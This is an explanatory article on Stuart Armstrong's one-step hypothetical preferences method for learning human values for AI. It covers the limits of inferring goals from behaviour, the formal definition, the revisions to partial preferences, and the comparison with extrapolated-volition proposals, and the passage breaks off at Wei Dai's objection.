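# One-step hypothetical preferences: inferring what a person would want after a little reflection

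## What the method tries to find out, and why asking or watching is not enough

A one-step hypothetical is a short question that makes a person judge something they had not thought about before, without a long argument that might change their mind. For example, if explorers found a living tribe of Neanderthals, should its members have human rights? Few people have a ready answer, but most could give one fairly quickly by drawing on what they already think about persons, animals and law. The questioner hopes to learn from the reply how the person's present views apply to a new case. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the method while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to use such judgements to help tell an artificial intelligence (AI) what a particular person wants.

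By the end of January 2019, Armstrong had published the idea in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the post that contains the Neanderthal question, and followed it with a small worked example. His June 2019 research agenda used one-step hypotheticals as the source of a person's basic preferences and aimed to combine those preferences into a single utility function. He sought an adequate result rather than an elegant one, because he thought elegant ones were likely to lose things people care about. He estimated that this approach had at least a 10% chance of working. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview that September, the host quoted this estimate and Armstrong's 95% estimate that some of the ideas would help other approaches to AI alignment. Both estimates are his guesses about his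 own unfinished project.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's judgement that one outcome is better than another. A utility function gives every outcome a number, including outcomes the person has never imagined, so that U(A) > U(B) whenever the person prefers A to B.

People carry partial preferences in their heads. A partial preference is a judgement, inside one mental model, that one situation is better than another with everything else held fixed. In the interview, Armstrong gave the example of someone planning a trip to the cinema who would rather go with a certain friend than without. The model contains the film, the person and whether the friend is there, and the judgement would stay the same if almost everything else in the universe were different. Each partial preference also has a weight, a number for how strongly the person holds it, because a mild wish for company should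 count for less than an overwhelming desire for chocolate.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Someone who wants a slice of cake and also wants to be thin has two ordinary preferences that conflict. If they also want their long-term wishes to take priority in such conflicts, they have a meta-preference.

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a utility function is the right way to represent what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against basing alignment on preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a narrower objection, using the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A utility function can record that she values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. This objection holds against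 a finished utility function, but it has less force against partial preferences, because a questioner can change one detail of a situation and keep the rest the same. For example, the questioner could ask whether Miriam would want the vaccine if flu had died out. If she says no, the questioner has learned something about her reasons that her visit to the clinic did not show.

### What behaviour leaves open

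The obvious alternative to asking people what they want is to watch what they do. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's reward function, a scoring of actions and situations, from their behaviour. This can work very well on narrow tasks. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project that learned travellers' tastes in routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They note that inverse reinforcement learning and its older counterpart in economics both assume people act to maximise an expected reward. Even under that assumption, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

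Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without the assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, with biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence when p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further watching would add nothing.

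Even this observer cannot narrow down the goal, because for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

A choice between two actions shows how bad the ambiguity is. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call, matching his bet and settling the hand, or fold, giving up the hand. She has the better cards, and she calls. If we score the action she takes as 1 and the other as 0, at least three explanations of her behavior fit those scores.

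| What Alice wants | Score for calling | Score for folding | How she plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win the money | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Calls |
| To lose the money | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Calls |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Calls regardless of score | Calls |

The middle row describes a perfectly incompetent Alice, who wants to lose and reliably picks the action that serves that goal worst. Watching more hands of poker cannot rule it out, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every action unchanged. An assistant that accepted this description would help Alice lose her money.

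Occam's razor, the rule that favours the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to choose among the three accounts in the table, though most people would instinctively reject the middle row as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. All three accounts need little more than that description plus a few instructions, which puts them close to the minimum. The top row is also absurd when extended over a whole life, because it implies that the person wanted exactly what they did, including every mistake.

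Suppose a sensible account exists that captures both the person's goals and their biases. Negating both the goal and the planner gives a mirror-image account that is only about two minus signs longer, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favours the wrong accounts. The sensible account would have to record, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

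Whatever an assistant does, there is some possible goal under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

People nevertheless read one another's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which people did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of the argument by Armstrong, responded to the hope that machine learning might recover a person's biases and goals together: "Not without more assumptions." A more intelligent observer would not solve the problem by itself either. A very capable AI could predict what people will do, what they will say they want and what they would agree to after reflection, but somebody would still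 have to decide which of these counts as what they want.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) finds similar limits in milder conditions. It studies a person who is still finding out what they like and whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out which action is best for that person, but no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others unless the observer assumes something more specific about how the person errs. This matters for Armstrong's project, which needs weights as well as rankings.

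In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a user who misperceives results at a fixed rate. If the user notices only half of all successes, an option that succeeds 80% of the time looks to them like one that succeeds 40% of the time. Their choices then follow the same pattern as those of a user who sees results accurately and whose option really succeeds 40% of the time, so anyone who sees only the choices can only guess which user is which. Biechy and colleagues found that an observer can detect confirmation bias, in which confident people discount bad news, by intervening to force a run of failures. But the same test can fail to detect misperception at a fixed rate.

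### Why ordinary questions fall short

Asking people directly sometimes avoids these problems, but people lie in court, in politics and in company, and even honest answers can depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 American survey. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Support for the communist journalists roughly doubled, perhaps because people who had just claimed a freedom for their own side found it harder to refuse it to the other. Neither order obviously revealed what respondents truly valued.

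Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about their taste in music or their political beliefs, although they could bring either to mind if asked. *One-step hypothetical preferences* calls such tastes and beliefs "accessible but not accessed". An ordinary question, which Armstrong calls a zero-step question, retrieves them, but it retrieves nothing about Neanderthal rights from a person who has never considered the subject.

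Armstrong gets around both problems by locating preferences in the mental models people use when they judge something good or bad. He told the Future of Life Institute that liars usually know they are lying because their words differ from what they are modelling inside. The poker game shows why it helps to look at these models, since two players can make the same move for different reasons. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, both versions of Alice are competent. One wants the money, works out her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win. The other wants to flatter Bob, takes his confident play as a sign that he has the stronger hand, and calls because she expects to lose. Locating preferences in this reasoning is itself a normative assumption, which Armstrong presents as a choice rather than a discovery. A one-step hypothetical is then a way of getting a person to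 run a mental model they would otherwise never have run.

### Four faults in human values

In many of his posts, Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. The method has a separate part to deal with each of these faults.

Values are changeable because moods shift and people revise their principles to suit what they have already done. Armstrong therefore picks a single moment, or a short period around it, and asks only what the person prefers then. Values are also manipulable because other people, or an AI that is learning them, can influence them. To limit this, he keeps the prompts short and removes any incentive for the questioner to influence the result. Finally, values are contradictory, as those of hypocrites and dieters are. Armstrong weights the conflicting partial preferences and adds them together, because he thinks few human preferences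 are exact opposites and a compromise usually exists.

Armstrong considered those three relatively easy and worried more about underdefined values. He gave the interviewer the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and then starts to behave like an authoritarian. Citizens may firmly believe that they should resist tyranny and that they should put up with a disappointing election result until the next vote, but this situation has features of both. In Armstrong's view, people have no partial preference about it yet, and the one they form will depend on things like which facts reach them first. A stranger case is a race of beings bred to want slavery, who want it strongly but do not enjoy it. Most objections to slavery rely on coercion, misery and unwillingness occurring together, which they don't in this case.

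The method uses one-step hypotheticals to handle underdefined values, and statistical learning to extend the answers to cases nobody asks about. If a person has no preference until the question is asked, the questioner cannot simply be discovering one, and Armstrong accepts this. When a reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he replied that he expected some of both.

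### Where the stability comes from

Armstrong wanted a result that would not change over time. The synthesis describes the person at one fixed moment, so later changes of heart do not alter it. The result is also a utility function, which he expects to survive self-modification, meaning that an agent able to rewrite its own goals would have little reason to rewrite that one.

Armstrong gives the example of someone who trades a chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then the cherry pie for maple pie, and would then trade the maple pie for the mousse. If each swap costs a penny, this person can pay forever and always end up back with the mousse. Most people notice the circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong thinks this kind of pressure moves any agent with control over its own preferences towards a utility function, and that it is better to build one deliberately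 than to end up with one by accident.

The interviewer objected that a person might want their preferences to depend on the order of events. Armstrong replied that a utility function can include that too, if it assigns its numbers to whole histories. This answers the objection, but a utility function over whole histories can fit almost any pattern of choice, so the form alone guarantees rather little about how an agent will behave. Such a function also does not make the person content with the outcome. Armstrong expected most people to reject a computed version of their values, largely because a machine had given it to them.

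He expected replies to one-step hypotheticals to contradict each other as phrasing and timing varied, more often than replies to ordinary questions do. But he also expected the replies to be far from random, and the way they changed with the wording to provide useful information.

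## Defining a one-step hypothetical

Armstrong wanted a definition of preference that covered the many judgements a person could make but isn't currently making. In *One-step hypothetical preferences* he first described what goes on in someone's head when they judge one thing better than another, and then what a questioner may do to prompt such a judgement.

### The model in the person's head

Armstrong's example is gossip, and a slightly milder version of it illustrates every part of the definition. Rosa is thinking about four friends, Adam, Ben, Carla and Dan, and about who is dating whom. This is her mental model, M. The things that can vary in it are its properties, and each property has a list of possible values. Whether Ben and Carla are dating is a property with two values, yes and no. Four friends make six possible couples, so the model has six properties of this kind. It also has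 twelve properties for what the friends believe about each other, because each of the four can have beliefs about the three possible couples among the other three. One of these is whether Dan thinks Ben and Carla are a couple. Each belief property has three values: together, not together and doesn't know.

A state gives a value to all eighteen properties. There are about 34 million ways to do that, and nobody thinks about them one by one, so Armstrong works with sets of states. Suppose Rosa hears that Ben is dating Carla, that Dan hasn't realised, and that Dan wrongly thinks Carla is dating Adam. This narrows down four properties:

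- Ben and Carla: together
- Adam and Carla: not together
- Dan's belief about Ben and Carla: not together, or doesn't know
- Dan's belief about Adam and Carla: together

The other fourteen properties can take any value, so the gossip describes a set of about 1.9 million states. Armstrong calls a set basic if a list like this one can describe it, property by property. He also allows any union of basic sets, because some thoughts can't be described by a single one. For example, in "Carla is dating either Ben or Adam, but not both", the permitted value for each couple depends on the other. He remarks that the notation looks very unintuitive compared with how easily people follow gossip.

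The definition also needs to connect the states in Rosa's head to the world outside it. It does this with a map from each set of states to a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. The gossip maps to every world in which Dan is mistaken and Ben is dating Carla. Those worlds differ in the weather, the football results and everything else Rosa isn't thinking about. Without this map, an AI could know exactly what Rosa had judged and still not know which worlds would satisfy her.

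Symbol grounding is the philosophical problem of linking symbols to things. In his June 2019 agenda, Armstrong suggested treating it as an empirical matter, where a variable in Rosa's head is about Ben and Carla if its value helps to predict what they are doing. He also warned against picking very complicated variables, because someone searching a whole brain could find one that matched almost any fact by chance.

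The last piece is the judgement function, J, which takes two sets of states and returns a number. Let L be the gossip above, and let T be the same situation except that Dan knows the truth. Rosa values honesty between friends, so J(L, T) might be −1. The minus sign means she thinks L is worse than T, and the size of the number is the weight of her preference. If she minded twice as much, J(L, T) would be −2. Armstrong admits that weight is hard to define, but he needs only the relative weights of a person's preferences.

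J must be antisymmetric, which means that J(A, B) = −J(B, A). If J(L, T) is −1, then J(T, L) must be 1, because Rosa can't think each situation better than the other. J must also be partial, which means that it has a value for only some pairs. If Rosa has never compared Dan's being deceived with Adam and Ben's becoming a couple, J has no value for that pair. A value of 0 would instead mean that she had compared the two and found them equally good. Armstrong requires at least one real comparison, since otherwise Rosa would have a model but no preference.

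### Prompting a judgement

A hypothetical is a short intervention that leads a person to form a model and make a judgment within it. A question from a friend, an email, or something striking on a television in the background could make Rosa wonder whether Dan ought to know.

Under the definition, Rosa only has to think, not speak, so lies and politeness don't affect the result. She might assure Ben that she has no problem with his secret while privately judging that Dan deserves better, and her private judgement is what counts. A real questioner cannot see that judgement and usually has to rely on what people say. Armstrong accepts statements as good evidence in situations where people are likely to be truthful about their thoughts.

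Now imagine a list of every short intervention that anyone could make on Rosa at a certain time. For each one, the definition assumes there is a fact about which model she would form and how she would judge within it. Armstrong's counterfactual map records these facts:

intervention → (M, J)

Two wordings of the same question are separate entries on the list and may lead to different models or different judgements within the same model. The map is counterfactual because almost none of the interventions will ever happen. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, considered someone pricing a small violin and thought a questioner could ask one question, or perhaps two, before the person's attitude to the violin changed. An AI would therefore have to estimate nearly all of the map.

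### Three limits on the questioner

Armstrong wanted the map to describe Rosa as she is, so he limited the interventions in three ways.

The intervention must be short, because a sentence or two leaves little room for persuasion. Armstrong hoped for something close to "an unvarnished initial reaction". In the June agenda he added that more interaction with a person lets a questioner create more extreme preferences. He gave no maximum length.

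The period must also be short, because a long one leaves more time for Rosa's views to drift or for someone to manipulate them. But a very short period gives too much importance to passing urges, and a map for a single instant would miss a lot, since Rosa might be running for a bus when the question came. Armstrong suggested something like a week, which gives her some better moments to think, although he considered instinctive reactions informative too.

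Finally, the intervention must be the first in that period. If the list contains a thousand questions, we can picture a thousand copies of Rosa's week with one question in each, so that no answer can influence another.

In the 1950 survey about journalists, only the answers to the question asked first would count, which showed 36% support for communist journalists and 90% for American ones. These answers still conflict even without the effect of order. If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 54% of them (90 minus 36) would have granted American journalists a freedom they refused to communist ones. The method has to deal with that contradiction later.

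A reader worried that someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random, then invent reasons and stick to the answer. Armstrong replied that this was not really relevant, because he did not plan to carry out all these interventions. That works as a defense of the definition, but it is less helpful to anyone who puts such questions to real people.

The rule about first interventions is also incomplete. Armstrong's examples of interventions include a question from a friend, and friends ask many questions in an ordinary week. To apply the rule, someone would have to separate the questioner's interventions from everything that would have happened to Rosa anyway.

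### Two uses of the term

These limits allow questions about familiar topics. A question about Dan would meet them even if Rosa had been thinking about him for days. In January, however, Armstrong used the name "one-step hypothetical" only for prompts about issues the person had not considered before. Besides the Neanderthal example, he suggested philosophical thought experiments such as the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and ideas that cut across a person's usual political loyalties.

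By June, Armstrong was using "one-step hypothetical" for any short question that leaves people close to their normal state of mind. This wider use has to include questions about familiar subjects, because otherwise the utility function would leave out preferences such as a lifelong love of tea. He used the term the same way in *Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example from October 2019 about an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes. There he asks the robot one-step hypotheticals about where a red cube should go, which is the subject it knows best.

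Armstrong's June wording seems to allow questions about strange subjects as long as the person stays in an ordinary state of mind. He wrote that the questions should not put people in unusual mental situations, but he included questions about heaven and hell and about what to do if plants were conscious. Asking people to imagine that their family is in space takes a few words and hardly changes their state of mind, while a long account of life on a spaceship could sway them. Armstrong would still give less weight to judgements about extreme cases, because familiar words may stop meaning what they usually mean. For example, a conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense.

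The January sense is more useful for deciding how far to trust an answer. Answers about new subjects are likely to be less consistent, and a questioner who uses one name for both kinds of question could forget this.

### Simple and composite answers

A short question can still start a long train of thought. Armstrong's example is based on the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. Ten firefighters could go in to save a relic said to be part of the cross on which Jesus died, but there is a 10% chance that all ten would die. Is it better if they go in?

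One person might immediately reply that no object of sentimental value is worth a human life. Another might reply that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten lives. Armstrong would call both answers simple, because each person forms one model and makes one comparison.

His own answer took longer. He was sure the relic was not genuine, but he thought it was an important medieval object, and he values those. He does not particularly miss lost historical treasures, though. He considered how believers and French people would feel. He treated a 10% chance of ten deaths as roughly equivalent to one certain death. He also noted that firefighters accept danger as part of the job, but that these firefighters were probably young and had many years to lose. He decided that the relic was not worth the risk, and added that he would change his mind if the risk were lower or more people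 treasured the object.

Armstrong's final "no" is a composite preference that does not exist in any single model. He reached it by combining many partial preferences through a chain of reasoning, and he counts the reasoning as a meta-preference because it determines what he considers and what he ignores. A questioner should therefore record the parts and leave out the final answer. Otherwise the questioner would count Armstrong's concern for the firefighters twice and treat any mistake in his reasoning as something he wants.

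Suppose someone asks the sorting robot whether a red cube is better in the red-cube bin or on the conveyor belt. The robot has no direct comparison to draw on, so it works out the answer from two simple preferences: the bin is better than the floor, and the floor is better than the belt.

One clue to whether a person's answer is simple or composite is whether it changes with the details. Someone who thinks that no object is worth a life will give the same reply if the risk falls to 5% or the relic becomes more famous. Armstrong's reply could change in either case, because he was weighing both the risk and the relic's fame. But each new version of the question is another intervention, and the definition allows only the first. The question's wording doesn't show which kind of answer a person will give either, since the Notre-Dame question can produce a simple answer from one person and a composite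 answer from another.

### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

One reader doubted that J is antisymmetric. Let A be "I eat an apple" and O be "I eat an orange". Today the reader would rather have the apple, so J(A, O) is positive. Tomorrow the reader would rather have the orange, so J(O, A) is positive, but antisymmetry does not allow both to be positive.

The reader thought a hidden property of A and O, such as the day, might resolve the problem if the reader had failed to notice it. But the reader's main worry was that if people can so easily overlook something relevant when choosing between two pieces of fruit, an AI that relies on the same formalism might overlook things that matter far more.

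Armstrong replied that these preferences are conditional. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, published in June 2019, he described someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants an orange only after a week of apples. Once the model includes the day, the contradiction disappears:

- J(apple on a weekday, orange on a weekday) > 0
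- J(apple at the weekend, orange at the weekend) < 0

The definition also answers the formal objection. Each J belongs to a model that the person forms at a particular time, and antisymmetry applies only within that model. Two models formed on different days can therefore conflict without violating antisymmetry.

The worry about missing properties is harder to answer. The reader pointed out that conditions like these were not obvious, since Armstrong had needed to write a post about them, so there might be others that nobody had spotted. Armstrong described a related problem, in which someone wants an apple today and will want an orange tomorrow, but believes today that they will want another apple. If asked today what they will want tomorrow, they will sincerely give the wrong answer. Armstrong called this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess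 preferences over a period of time. He thought that a meta-preference for being free to follow one's changing tastes could, in theory, solve the problem even if preferences were assessed at a single moment.

Conditional preferences could also be used to get around the limits on the questioner. For example, someone might answer that they want to prefer X if they ever hear a convincing argument for it. Taken literally, this short answer would allow hours of persuasion. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, is enough to meet its condition.

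More fundamentally, the same reader doubted that anything in the human mind actually is a preference. On this view, "preference" is a name people give to a pattern in what they do. No change to J would answer this doubt, which is about Armstrong's starting assumption rather than his formalism.

### Why Armstrong revised partial preferences

During 2019 Armstrong kept the idea of a hypothetical but changed his account of the partial preferences it brings out. *Partial preferences and models*, from March, divides the description of a world into a foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and a background z, which contains everything else. A partial preference then consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

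y⁺ with z is better than y⁻ with z, for every background z.

Armstrong's example is deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include how tired he is and how he would look to passers-by. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe are in the background. "Every background" means every reasonable one, because Voyager 2 would affect his decision if it were about to land on him. In Rosa's case, the foreground is whether Dan knows the truth.

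This version expresses "everything else being equal" neatly. But it compares only two foreground values, so it cannot express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. A questioner could record a separate preference for each pair of numbers, but that would split what seems to be a single thought. Armstrong considered this a major flaw.

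His next version used a preorder. This is a ranking in which everything is at least as good as itself, and in which A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. It can leave some things unranked. If w(n, v) is a world with n smiling people and v describes everything else, then

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v) whenever n ≤ m.

Worlds with different values of v remain unranked, so the preference still concerns only smiles. But preorders also allow tangles and circles. Armstrong's example of a circle is someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. Turning such rankings into a utility function took a complicated optimisation procedure.

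In *Toy model piece #4*, Armstrong returned to his original intuition and defined a partial preference in a third way, as a rule that takes a world and returns a similar but worse one. For smiles, the rule removes one smile. Applying it repeatedly reduces three smiles to two, then one, then none, which gives a chain of ranked worlds. For Rosa, the rule takes a world in which Dan knows the truth and returns an otherwise identical world in which he is deceived, so each chain contains only two worlds.

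The rule must be one-to-one, so it never turns two different worlds into the same worse world. The worlds it ranks therefore form separate chains or closed loops. Armstrong treats all the worlds in a loop as equally good.

The new version also works where no single division into foreground and background would. Suppose someone thinks that a larger population is always better. A village might have room for thousands of people, while an interstellar civilisation could hold far more than a trillion. We can't give the village a trillion inhabitants while keeping everything else about it fixed, but a rule that removes one person makes sense in both places.

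A reader asked how the new version would handle someone who prefers apples to both bananas and peaches, since the rule can replace an apple with only one of them. Armstrong proposed recording two preferences in such cases. Another reader noted that the rule is a special kind of preorder. Armstrong agreed but found the rule more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in mind.

### Sorting four questions

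Someone who wants one-step answers, in the narrower January sense, can check three things in order:

1. Is the prompt short enough to leave the person's views as they were? If not, it is too long.
2. Does the person already have an answer? If so, the question is zero-step.
3. Can the person answer with a single comparison? If so, it is one-step. If they need a chain of reasoning, the answer is composite.

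The events a prompt describes can make it too long, as can its number of words. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong considers what a person would want if they became poor. Their preferences might depend on whether they lost their money through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment, so a questioner could influence the answer by choosing the cause.

The table applies the checks to Rosa. Someone else might sort the questions differently, particularly the third, which a person with a strict rule against lying could answer at once.

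| Question for Rosa | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mind when your friends lie to each other? | Zero-step | She has had a view on this for years. |
| If Dan could take a pill to forget that his friends had deceived him, would it be better if he took it? | One-step | She has never considered it, and she can answer by comparing Dan with and without the memory. |
| Ben and Carla plan to tell Dan after his exams, but he has just asked you about them. Should you tell him now? | Composite | She weighs honesty, Dan's exams and her loyalty to Ben and Carla. |
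| Here is the story of ten years in which kind lies kept a group of friends together. Now that you have read it, should Dan know the truth? | Too long | The story could change her view of honesty, and whoever wrote it chose what happened. |

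## Choosing how much reflection to allow

The story about kind lies was too long a prompt for Rosa because it could have changed her view of honesty. But someone could argue that she should hear it, because an opinion she would drop after ten more minutes of thought may not be worth recording. Anyone defending the one-step limit therefore has to answer people who would allow more reflection as well as people who would allow none.

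Maya likes visiting a zoo that keeps its chimpanzees in cages. A questioner who wants to know her views could stop at any of these points:

- No reflection: does Maya approve of the zoo?
- One step: if one of the chimpanzees learned enough sign language to ask to leave, should the zoo let it go?
- Extended idealisation: what would Maya think of the zoo if she knew everything about chimpanzees and had spent years on the arguments?

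Maya can't answer the question about her idealised self because she hasn't done the thinking, so someone else has to extrapolate the answer for her.

### Taking people as they are

A questioner who allows no reflection has little chance to influence Maya, but has to treat her current view as final. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, criticises a kind of relativism on which an act is wrong for you exactly when you disapprove of it. If that were true, Maya could never be mistaken about the zoo. She would have no reason to think more about it, and changing her mind would never count as progress.

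The post targets a theory of what makes acts wrong, whereas Armstrong only wants to describe what a person prefers. But people also make mistakes about what they prefer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a writer on AI safety, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. A friend who simply handed over box A would not be helping him.

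Armstrong corrects mistakes like Fred's. In his June 2019 agenda, he imagines a man who wants to date someone because he expects the relationship to make him happy and respected. Armstrong would record the man's wishes for happiness and respect, and an AI acting on them would steer him away from the relationship if it would bring neither. So the one-step limit applies to a person's values, but Armstrong sets no similar limit on correcting their factual beliefs.

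Learning a fact can be hard to distinguish from changing one's values. Armstrong notes that someone might want to be an anarchist only if anarchism turned out to make humanity flourish. If they learned that it did, they would have learned a fact, but to their friends it would look like a change of values.

### The fully informed self

Richard Brandt in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986 used extended idealisation to explain what is good for a person. Brandt tests a desire by confronting it with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, and seeing whether it survives. Railton imagines a version of the person who has complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what this informed version would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for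 itself. For example, someone who knew how every detective novel ended would have no wish to read one, but might still want their uninformed self to enjoy it.

In a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) compares this approach to a standard account of colour, on which a lemon is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person in certain conditions. Similarly, a career is good for Maya if it would look good to her once she was well informed.

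The judge has to be Maya, or some version of her, because these philosophers want her good to depend on her own concerns. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to their own.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky applied extrapolation to the whole of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It should then act where those wishes agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

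Fred also illustrates how far the extrapolation can go. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the danger. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because the plan would horrify Fred if his hatred faded.

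Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A person's actual decision is at zero distance. A wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. It is at medium distance if the person would need a lot of education and argument before agreeing, which is where Yudkowsky places Fred's rejection of the murder. A wish at long distance would be incomprehensible to them. A one-step answer is close to zero, because the person gives it themselves and needs no explanation.

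Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should look only a short distance beyond the friend's present wishes, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He thought an AI could look further but should trust distant wishes less, particularly when they call for action. If humanity's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should suspend its work or call a programmer instead of guessing.

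He wanted to allow that much reflection because of moral growth. Racial segregation on American buses was within living memory when he wrote, and he suspected that some practices that seem normal today, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages, will horrify later generations. Moral growth is a serious difficulty for the one-step method, because asking a white passenger on a segregated bus a short question might have revealed only the prejudice of the time.

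### Why Armstrong stops early

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong calls the method "a minimum extrapolation" and describes it as the first tentative step towards Yudkowsky's proposal. He asks what people would think if they faced a new problem and leaves aside what they would think if they were cleverer.

One reason is that people would endorse almost anything in some situation, though it might take drugs or brain surgery. Armstrong therefore counts only the judgements a person would make in reasonably normal situations. It isn't normal to know far more and think far faster, so he gives no direct weight to what people would want in that state. If Maya wishes her preferences were closer to what she would want in that state, he counts her wish as one meta-preference among many.

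It is also hard to say where conversation ends and manipulation begins. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, points out that nearly everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute chat with someone who disagrees with them, and most people object to brainwashing. He then asks what we should think if the two were the same. No human can take over most people's minds in ten minutes, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might. This is a reason to keep prompts short, but it also means that short prompts give less protection, because a sentence that would be harmless from a friend might not be harmless from an AI that had chosen it from a million alternatives.

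Armstrong's other main reason is that even when nobody manipulates people, their values could drift as they reflect, or wander at random until they settle. In a simple model of this, Maya's opinion of zoos starts at 4 on a scale from 0 (complete approval) to 10 (wanting every zoo closed). Each argument she hears moves her one point up or down with equal probability, and she stops listening when she reaches 0 or 10.

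If she starts at k on a scale from 0 to n, then

chance of ending at n = k/n, and average number of arguments = k(n − k).

So Maya has a 40% chance of ending at 10 and a 60% chance of ending at 0, and she takes 24 arguments on average to reach one of them. She will then be completely firm in her view, even though she reached it by luck. Reflection can therefore stop changing her view without having found anything.

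Armstrong accepts the drawbacks of stopping reflection early. He says the utility function his method produces is not a reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The function will be tidier for philosophers, because they want tidy values. In his terms, the method removes a person's errors but keeps their evil, so the function for someone bigoted or selfish will be bigoted or selfish too.

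### Whether longer thought improves an opinion

Armstrong thought that someone pricing a violin could answer only one or two questions before further answers became tainted. A commenter asked whether the earlier answers were the tainted ones, since we usually expect people's opinions to become "more rather than less valid" as they think for longer.

The model of Maya's opinion can include this objection. Suppose that wanting every zoo closed is the right view, and that each argument has a 60% chance of moving her towards it. Her chance of ending there rises from 40% to about 82%. But if the arguments on the other side are more persuasive, so that each argument has a 60% chance of moving her away from the right view, her chance falls to about 7%. Long reflection greatly amplifies a small bias in the arguments, in either direction.

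The commenter's point is therefore strongest where something leads people to favour better arguments. Someone deciding how much to pay for the violin could get a better idea of a sensible price by looking up what similar violins sell for. If they only heard the same question five more times, their later answers might mostly reflect impatience. Whether reflection steadies people's judgements in practice is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

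For questions about pure value, it is less clear what makes one argument better than another. Armstrong's answer depends on his view of morality, and Wei Dai disagreed with him on this point.

### The dispute with Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, objected in March 2019 that Armstrong's scheme seemed to assume moral anti-realism. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and anti-realists deny this. Dai was unsure which side was right and did not want to commit humanity to either.

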